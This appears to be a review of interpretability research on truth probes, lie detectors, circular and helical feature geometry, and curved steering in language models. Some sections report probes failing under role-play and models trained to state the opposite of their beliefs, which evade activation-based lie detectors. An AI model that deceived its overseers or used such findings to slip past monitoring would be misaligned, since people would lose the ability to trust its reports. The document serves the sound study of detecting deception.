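They then replayed two prewritten conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One, from an earlier study, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed positive throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative, even with the retrained direction.

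Gemma's own answers changed in much the same pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on a disputed answer key, which counts the claim that the model has no experiences as true. The margin also reversed on the chakra questions, which have clearer answers.

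Lampinen and colleagues got similar results in the consciousness conversation whether the replies were scripted or Gemma wrote its own to the same user messages. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A single exchange at the end of the chakras conversation, in which the model criticized its earlier replies, undid much of the reversal but left the margin below zero.

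Stories had much less effect. When the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun at the user's request, answers to related questions hardly moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a larger effect, but still far less than the conversations. The role the model plays seems to matter more than the ideas in the text. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, possibly because the smallest model makes less use of a long context. These results come from only a handful of conversations, because each needed its own questions.

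The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a different direction, at the last token before the answer, that made "Yes" more likely for both topics when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, adding the same vector made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another. Tan and colleagues had already found that one vector can have opposite effects on different questions, but Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal on the same questions. Their experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction, which came from a later token.

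### New positions for familiar words

Context can also change the positions of a whole set of words relative to one another in activation space. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only a list of words made by stepping at random from each word to one of its neighbors. They then averaged each word's recent activations and plotted the averages along the two axes of greatest variation. After about 1,400 words, the plot showed the grid.

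To measure the change, they added up the squared distances between the average activations $\bar{h}_i$ of neighboring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \|\bar{h}_i - \bar{h}_j\|^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise. As the list grew, $E$ fell to its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word.

Models usually place the days of the week in a circle. Park, Lee and colleagues gave a model lists of days generated from a ring with the days in a shuffled order, and with enough text, the model followed the new order. The usual order still occupied the two strongest axes, and the new ring appeared on the third and fourth. A probe for the usual order could therefore keep working while missing the order the model was using.

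The grid may partly have a simpler cause. Attention can copy information about the previous word into an activation, and in these lists the previous word is always a neighbor on the grid. Averaging the activations would then pull neighbors together even if the model hadn't inferred the grid's structure. However, in a preliminary test, changing activations along the main axes affected how well the model named valid next words, so the arrangement probably isn't just a side effect.

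### Three explanations

Three different things could have happened to the truth direction in the chakras conversation:

- **The direction moved.** The activations still separate true claims about chakras from false ones, but along a different direction.
- **The assessment changed.** The direction still represents what the model treats as true, and the conversation changed what that is.
- **The probe tracked the expected answer.** The direction represented the answer that the context calls for all along, and in ordinary conversations that is usually the true one.

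Different tests bear on each:

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The direction moved | Train a new probe within the conversation and test it on claims it hasn't seen | The new probe separates true from false, along a direction whose readings differ from the old one's |
| The assessment changed | Challenge the claim, and ask questions whose answers depend on it | The model defends the claim and reasons from it, and the old direction still predicts both |
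| The probe tracked the expected answer | Use prompts that call for a false answer when the model knows the true one | The projection follows the answer the prompt calls for |

The old probe still classified the general questions correctly, so the direction as a whole probably didn't move. The model's representation of the truth of chakra claims could have moved on its own. In the argument between two copies of a model, the margin reversed each time Gemma switched sides, which fits a changing role better than a lasting change of assessment.

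Activations can move along a direction when the context changes, even if the direction keeps its meaning. *Goodfire's Meandering on Manifolds* traces how activations in Llama 3.1 8B move along a surface representing emotions while the model reads a story. If a happy story turns sad, the activation should move, and the surface can keep its meaning. Truth can work similarly when earlier text bears on a claim. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), moving a premise along a truth direction partly determined where related sentences fell along it. But a sentence's position also shifted considerably with context that should have had no bearing on its truth.

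### Separating truth from the expected answer

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built prompts that call for false answers the model knows to be false. They gave three models, including Gemma 3 27B, one of 15 roles whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They then placed both the true and the false answer after the role's prompt, so a probe couldn't get the label from the prompt alone.

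In three more tests, the true answer lacked something that usually accompanies truth. In one, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made the true answer less probable. In another, the model played a character who privately held a false belief. In the last, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model "answered" either (13) or [11].

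The table gives the AUROC of four of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backward.

| What the probe learned from | Playing a role | True answer less probable | Character believes the false answer | True answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
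| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the formatting test. The eighth passed it but got the character test entirely backward. These directions evidently represent instruction-following as well as truth. Yet probes trained on plain true and false statements did very well when the true answer was improbable, so they weren't just detecting which answer was more likely.

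The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly, with both answers labeled by their actual truth, so its perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising. But the training data contained none of the 15 roles, so the score of 0.976 shows that what the model would normally treat as true can still be read along one fixed direction while it plays a role. The probe's AUROC never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models.

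A probe that passes tests for known confounders may still fail in other contexts. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when the model played a role. Something other than those three confounders must have caused the failure.

In a related test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as the lies, because they broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on this test, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1. Scores near chance suggest that the probe tracks a mixture of the two, or neither.

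Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that directions for correctness, safety and social bias really follow the model's own answer probabilities. If 70% of a model's sampled responses to a question give Paris as the answer, then Paris has a mass of 0.7, however the responses word it. Let $m(a)$ be the mass of answer $a$, and $\bar{h}(a)$ the average activation after the model gives it. The hypothesis says that one direction $w$ satisfies the following for every question and every pair of answers with different masses:

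$$\log \frac{m(a)}{m(b)} \; w \cdot \big(\bar{h}(a) - \bar{h}(b)\big) > 0$$

To test this, they trained correctness probes on two sets of answer pairs, always labeling the right answer as positive. The model favored the right answer in one set and the wrong answer in the other. In all twelve comparisons on the same new questions, probes from the first set beat a baseline that picked the answer with the highest average log probability, and probes from the second set fell below it. Probes trained only to rank wrong answers by their mass could still pick out right ones. Steering followed the same pattern in a small Gemma model, where a single vector favored whichever answer the model had preferred at the start, right or wrong.

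This shows that the directions don't follow the dataset's answer key when the model favors a different answer. But a model that favors a wrong answer may also treat it as true, so the results would be the same if the direction represented the model's own assessment of what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues' first special test better separates the model's preference from its assessment of truth, because the model knew the right answer but a misleading context made the wrong one more probable. In that test, probes trained on plain statements followed the truth.

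### Does a role change what the model treats as true?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested directly whether role-play changes a model's assessment of claims. Models played historical figures such as Darwin, and the paper compared false claims the figure would have accepted with false claims the figure would have rejected. Prompts alone changed what the models said but had little effect on a truth probe, although the accepted falsehoods did score somewhat higher than the rejected ones. It made little difference whether the claims appeared in the user's turn or the model's own.

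Training could affect the model more deeply. The table shows probe scores for Llama 3.3 70B, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. It also shows how often the model defended a false claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

| Training | Shift of false claims toward true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
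|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on a written account of the character, plus self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims from the other two, and its shift is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities. With that caveat, the model trained on harmful data comes closest to a changed assessment, because both its activations and its behavior changed. The character-trained model defended its claims about as often with less than half the shift, so a probe reading alone can understate how persistently a model will defend a falsehood.

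The harmful training also rotated the truth direction. Probes from before and after the training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. The rotation can't have produced the shift, because the original probe showed at least as large a shift as the later one.

Detecting deception is harder when training has given the model a hidden belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. On the trained models, the two activation probes and a classifier using answer probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that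 current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

The results of Lampinen and colleagues and those of von Klinski and colleagues have not been reconciled. Both groups studied Gemma 3 27B and trained probes on prompts that called for wrong answers. Lampinen's probe reversed on the topic of a long conversation, while von Klinski's kept working when a short prompt assigned a role. The length of the conversation could explain the difference, but Lampinen's group also read the activation at "Yes" or "No" and used only one kind of misleading prompt, while von Klinski's group read it at the end of the response. Running von Klinski's probe on the chakras conversation would be a direct test. If it still separated true from false, the model's usual assessment would have persisted through the conversation, and Lampinen's probe would have been reading something else.

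## Which concepts need more than one dimension?

A concept needs more than one dimension if it has several independent parts, as a place has a latitude and a longitude, or if its values lie along a curve, as the days of the week seem to. Truth needs only one, because a claim is either true or false and two values always fit on a line, even if the line changes with the context. A network can also store information in the size of a vector instead of its position along a line, so that no direction isolates it.

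### A test for multidimensional features

Any set of points in a plane has two coordinates, so we need a way to distinguish a genuinely two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features side by side. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed one. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives a list of numbers for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the coordinates, then split them into two parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of these conditions:

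- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are a possible example.
- **Mixture:** for some share $w$ of the inputs, $b$ is exactly zero, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest:

$$p(a, b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,q(a, b)$$

Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, and $q$ describes the remaining inputs. A set of dog breeds, each with its own axis, is a mixture because only one breed is active at a time.

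If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible. A continuous circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, a first coordinate of 0.6 means the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates depend on each other however we rotate them. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no line contains a sizeable share of the circle.

Real activations are too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close the activations came. They used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. A sparse autoencoder's training penalizes active directions. Two directions could describe the plane containing a circle, but both would be active for almost every point on it, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions around the circle instead, each covering a small part. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped directions with high cosine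 similarity and examined the activations each group could reconstruct.

In GPT-2, some groups of features place the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months. Few other interpretable examples turned up, perhaps because such features are rare or because the search method missed them.

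### The week as a circle

Put Monday at 0 degrees and space the seven days evenly, about 51.4 degrees apart. Saturday is then at 257.1 degrees. Moving two days forward means rotating by 102.9 degrees, which takes Saturday to 360 degrees, or back to Monday. The same rotation takes Tuesday to Thursday. For any day's coordinates $(x, y)$ and $\theta = 2 \times 2\pi/7$, it is:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

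No single axis keeps the days in order. Along the axis through Monday, their positions are:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same position on the axis. Tilting the axis can separate them, but the positions still fall over one half of the week and rise over the other.

Steering has a similar problem, because adding one fixed vector cannot turn every day into the next. Seven additions would have to bring Monday back to Monday, so seven times the vector, and therefore the vector itself, must be zero. This holds in any number of dimensions. One direction can still detect a particular day. For example, a cutoff of 0.8 along Monday's direction separates Monday from the other six days.

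To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the activation at the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the whole activation from a problem that started on that day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the position's angle around the center.

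This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add by rotating it. Having a circle also doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers keep increasing, but their last digits repeat every ten. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They modeled the activation for each number $a$ from 0 to 99 as:

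$$h(a) \approx c_0\,a + \sum_{T \in \{2,\,5,\,10,\,100\}} \left( c_T \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} + s_T \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \right)$$

Here $c$ and $s$ are fixed vectors in activation space. With a single period $T$, the formula describes a helix: as the number increases, its representation moves along a line while going around a circle. The full version combines one line with four circles. The numbers 17 and 27 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, but at different points along the line.

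A model could add numbers by adding their angles. For 17 + 25 on the circle with period 10, seven tenths of a turn plus five tenths is 12 tenths, the same position as two tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 42 hundredths of a turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that all three models use this kind of method, which earlier researchers had named the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, and layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles.

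They tested the helix by patching it into GPT-J in place of the real activation for a number. The table shows how much each version raised the right answer's score, as a percentage of the rise from patching in the whole real activation. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but no repeating part. The "main axes" are the nine directions along which the activations vary most.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Main axes | Polynomial |
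|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| Subtract 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Divide by 5, rounding down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The helix did better than the main axes on addition and subtraction but worse on the other three tasks, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix leaves out. Dropping the line from the helix made little difference to addition, even though the line is close to the strongest single axis in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99. A researcher looking for a single "size of the number" direction would find a good one, but it would miss most of what the model uses to add.

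### Adding months as ordinary numbers

The same number circles turn up when a model adds months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of rotating the month circle.

The month circle was present at the word "August" in every layer. The model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

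Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the part of the activation that held the answer to each kind of problem. Copying this part from "6+8=" into a month question tended to make the model answer "February". Copying it from a month question with a sum of 14 into an addition problem tended to produce 14 and never produced a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both answers are March. Even when the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

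Directions found by this kind of search can have inflated effects, but here the researchers trained on each task separately and correctly predicted the results across tasks. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that followed the base-10 periods and had the same function for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Setting these neurons to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%.

The month circle therefore seems to supply the question's starting month, while the addition happens on the number circles. This qualifies the earlier finding that models use circles for modular addition, although Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and didn't test questions about counting backward or the time between two months.

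### Storing position as size

A network can also encode information without giving it any subspace of its own. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and has to keep the whole sequence in a single vector. The smallest networks learned to give each symbol $i$ a vector $e_i$ and shrink it according to its position:

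$$h \approx s_1 e_{i_1} + s_2 e_{i_2} + s_3 e_{i_3} + \dots, \qquad s_1 > s_2 > s_3 > \dots$$

Suppose symbol A is $(1, 0)$, symbol B is $(0, 1)$, and the scales for the first, second and third positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, A, B becomes $(1.1, 0.01)$. The largest part points toward A, so the network outputs A and subtracts it, leaving $(0.1, 0.01)$. It then outputs A again, which leaves $(0, 0.01)$, and finally B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. No direction isolates the second symbol, since A points the same way wherever it occurs.

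The table shows how often each of three methods for replacing a symbol in the stored sequence worked in networks with different vector sizes.

| What they edited | 64 numbers | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighboring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| The symbol's vector, scaled for its position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

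Only the scaled edit worked in the smallest networks. It also worked in the largest networks, but those had linear subspaces for each position, so the edit's success doesn't show that they rely on magnitude.

Lack of space probably explains the difference. Giving every symbol a separate direction at every position would take 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30. Nobody has shown that large language models use such a code. A transformer can access earlier tokens through attention, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector.

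### How a curve can still be linear

Circles and helices are easier than onions to reconcile with the idea that networks use directions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) described an activation as a sum of features, each with a strength $\rho_f$ and a value $z_f$:

$$h = \sum_f \rho_f\, v_f(z_f)$$

An ordinary one-directional feature has a fixed unit vector $v_f$, but for a feature such as color, the vector changes with the feature's value and traces a manifold within the feature's subspace. If values map to vectors continuously and one-to-one, the manifold must have the same topology as the concept's set of values. A range of values gives an open curve, a cycle gives a loop, and a set of separate values gives separate points.

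The curve bends, but the subspace is flat, so later layers can still read it with ordinary directions. Bending even lets them read more. Suppose a value $z$ runs from 0 to 1. If the activations lie on a straight line, no direction can score the middle higher than both ends. On the curve $(z, z^2)$, the direction $(1, -1)$ gives:

$$z - z^2$$

This is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. A model could use such a direction to recognize the 1950s among the years of the twentieth century. Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend their representations because such directions are useful. But usefulness may not be needed to explain the curves, because Karkada and colleagues obtained similar ones from word statistics alone.

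The theory also predicts that if the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on how far apart they are, the length of the curve between two values is proportional to the distance between them. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were too far apart. The fit was much better when Modell and colleagues measured time as $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, counting back from GPT-2's release, which gave a correlation of 0.99 between curve length and distance. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They tried the logarithm only after ordinary years had failed, so the logarithmic scale would be worth testing on a model released in a different year.

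### Seven days or a continuous ring?

Under the theory, the week should be a loop if a model represents time continuously, and seven separate points if it represents only the seven days. On the loop, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as Monday night. A smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days looks the same in both cases.

Engels and colleagues found a hint that Mistral represents the week as continuous. "Very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

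They first measured how strongly later layers responded to small changes in the activation at layer 2. Earlier research suggests that the activations a model normally produces lie in stable regions, where small changes have little effect. The response was weakest at each of the seven days and stronger between them. For changes along the ring, the response between days was 3.7 times as strong as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The evidence is clear along the ring in Llama and Mistral but weak in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues caution that a weak response may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces.

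Their results on time of day are stronger. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the ring represents continuous time, late Monday night should be more than 20 degrees toward Tuesday. But stating a time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. The model represented the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Pushing the activation halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours.

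Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days but moved closer to the center as the day became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the average distance from the center was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain. The model therefore seems to represent certainty by distance from the center. For neighboring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

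Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked at 32,799 short web excerpts ending in the name of a day. The activations spread into the gaps between days. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This left seven distinct clusters with little between them, so the surrounding text had mostly shifted all the days together. However, the test could have missed intermediate values, because every activation came from a word that names exactly one day.

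The days still lie in calendar order around a circle, neighboring days are the most similar, and the model uses the position on the circle to identify the day a problem starts from. But there is little evidence that the points between days mean anything. Gupta and colleagues note that days are naturally separate, so continuous concepts such as colors may give a different result.

Their findings also bear on whether the week is an irreducible feature. If the activations lie along seven spokes from a common center, we can describe them as seven ordinary directions, only one of which is active at a time. That is a mixture under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, so the feature would be reducible. The days differ from unrelated categories in that their directions share a plane, at angles that follow the order of the week.

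### Which shapes suit which concepts

Across these studies, a concept's shape roughly follows how its values relate to one another:

| Values | Usual shape | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposites | One direction | Gender in words, positive or negative sentiment |
| Ordered, with two ends | An open curve, often readable along one direction | Years |
| Ordered, with a repeating pattern | A line combined with circles | Numbers |
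| Cyclic | Points or a curve around a loop | Weekdays, months, colors |
| Separate categories | Clusters in no particular order | Dog breeds |

Theory supports parts of this pattern. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the account based on word statistics to other kinds of symmetry and explains why the circle of fifths from music theory appears in learned representations of chords. Lee and colleagues list the periodic table as another case that fits. It forms a spiral in Llama 3 70B, since chemical properties repeat as atomic number rises.

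The most systematic comparison of shapes is *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025). For each possible shape, the researchers calculated the distance $d_{ij}$ it predicts between every two values. A line puts January 1 and December 31 as far apart as possible, for example, while a circle puts them side by side. They then found the linear projection $W$ of the activations that best matched these distances and measured the remaining error on new examples:

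$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big(\|W h_i - W h_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

The best shapes usually matched the concept's meaning and were similar across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For instance, calendar dates formed a circle. Adding noise to the subspaces containing these shapes made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

But the errors for different shapes were often close, so the best shape may fit only slightly better than the next. The shape also changed when the same text ended in a different question, such as who was born in spring instead of who was born first. A concept can therefore have more than one shape in the same model. The code can also depend on network size, since small and large recurrent networks learned different codes for the same task.

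The pattern is therefore a reasonable first guess for dates, numbers and similar concepts, but it is much less certain for behaviors. Researchers can check the activations for dates against the calendar, but refusal and sycophancy have no agreed scale or set of categories to check against.

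## Does following the curve steer better than a straight line?

If a concept lies on a curve, or its direction varies between inputs, a method that accounts for this should steer better than one fixed vector, which moves every activation in the same straight line. Researchers tested five such methods in 2026. All five did better than their baselines in most tests, but they usually differed from those baselines in more than the shape of the path.

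### How a straight step leaves the curve

Suppose a model's activations for some concept lie on a circle of radius 1. Two values 90 degrees apart are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the vector from the first to the second is $(-1, 1)$. Adding half of it to the first gives:

$$(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)$$

This point is only 0.71 from the center, while the halfway point on the circle, $(0.71, 0.71)$, is 1 from the center. Later layers may never have received an activation this close to the center during training, so their response is hard to predict.

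Adding the whole vector lands exactly on the second value, so the curve doesn't matter if the researcher knows the starting point and wants to reach that value. But adding the same vector to $(0, 1)$ gives $(-1, 2)$, which is more than twice as far from the center as any normal activation. Adding a fixed vector can move activations off the curve if the researcher wants an intermediate value, scales the vector too much, or steers inputs that start in different places.

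Leaving the circle can be harmless. The point $(0.5, 0.5)$ is at the right angle, so a model that uses only the angle would treat it as a normal halfway point. The problem grows as the endpoints get farther apart. On an evenly spaced week, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, and the middle of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the center. By angle, Tuesday and Wednesday are the nearest days for the middle 67% of the arc, but for only the middle 29% of the line. Steady steps along the line should therefore keep the model at Monday for a while and then move it quickly to Thursday.

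### Following a known curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) saw jumps like this in Llama 3.1 8B, as described in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

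When steering followed the curve, the model's answers passed through the intermediate days in order. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

To measure the difference, they fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. If the answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop. The distance between an output $p$ and a point $q$ on this loop is:

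$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

This is zero if the two distributions are identical. The table shows the distance to the nearest normal output, added up over the 50 steps.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from normal as the curved path did, but some of that gap could come from information that the straight method erased. Wurgaft and colleagues overwrote the whole activation with a mixture of two averages on the straight path, whereas on the curved path they changed only 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Both methods are meant to produce the same answer at the two ends of the path, so comparing their outputs there would show how much the erased information matters.

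The curve also passes exactly through the average activation for every answer. Steering along it from Monday to Thursday therefore means replacing the model's activation with the Tuesday average along the way, which should make the model say "Tuesday" whether or not the points between the averages mean anything. Those points may not mean anything for weekdays, since Gupta and colleagues found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

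A second experiment is better evidence that the curve matters. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of normal outputs and had an optimizer search for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. Many different activations could produce the same outputs, so the search didn't have to follow the activation curve to match them. Yet the paths it found followed the curve much more closely than straight lines did. Their fit to the curve ($R^2$) was 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages. In three of the tasks, a penalty on unusually long or short activations may have helped bend the path, but the weekday search had no such penalty and its path fit the curve just as well.

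The approach also works in two dimensions. On a five-by-five version of Park, Lee and colleagues' word grid, steering along a fitted surface could change the row without changing the column, or the reverse. Steering in a straight line jumped between the endpoints.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the task is to find the right geometry rather than the right direction, and they suggest that ignoring curvature explains much of the brittleness of linear steering. Their experiments can't establish this for behaviors, because every concept they tested had a known order and the model's next word directly showed the concept's value. They say it is still an open question whether refusal or sycophancy has a geometry that researchers could recover this way.

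### Changing the mean without changing the spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous quantity. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution, so its outputs showed what mean and spread it had inferred. When the spread was the same but the mean differed, the activations lay along a curve.

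In one experiment, researchers tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The mean rose as intended, but the predicted numbers also became much more spread out. Steering along a fitted curve changed the mean while keeping the spread close to its original value.

This failure is a little surprising, because Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer. If the score for each number depended linearly on the activation, the halfway point would give each number $x$ a probability proportional to:

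$$\sqrt{p_{300}(x)\; p_{700}(x)} \;\propto\; e^{-(x - 500)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

That is a bell curve centered on 500 with the original spread $\sigma$, as intended. The extra spread must therefore come from predictions that aren't perfect bell curves, or from the rescaling the model applies before the output. So a curved set of activations doesn't guarantee that a straight step will fail, and when one does fail, the details of the output step can be the cause.

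It's also unclear whether a wide spread is unnatural. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The curved path is better for changing the mean without changing the spread, but the model doesn't follow it when the evidence changes.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish neighboring means. A probe trained on 300 and 350 became less accurate on means further from those values. There is therefore a usable direction for "a higher mean" at each point, but it changes as the mean increases. Steering with a smoothly changing combination of these probes kept the spread steady for means between about 300 and 500, but not all the way to 700.

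### Learning the shape of a behavior

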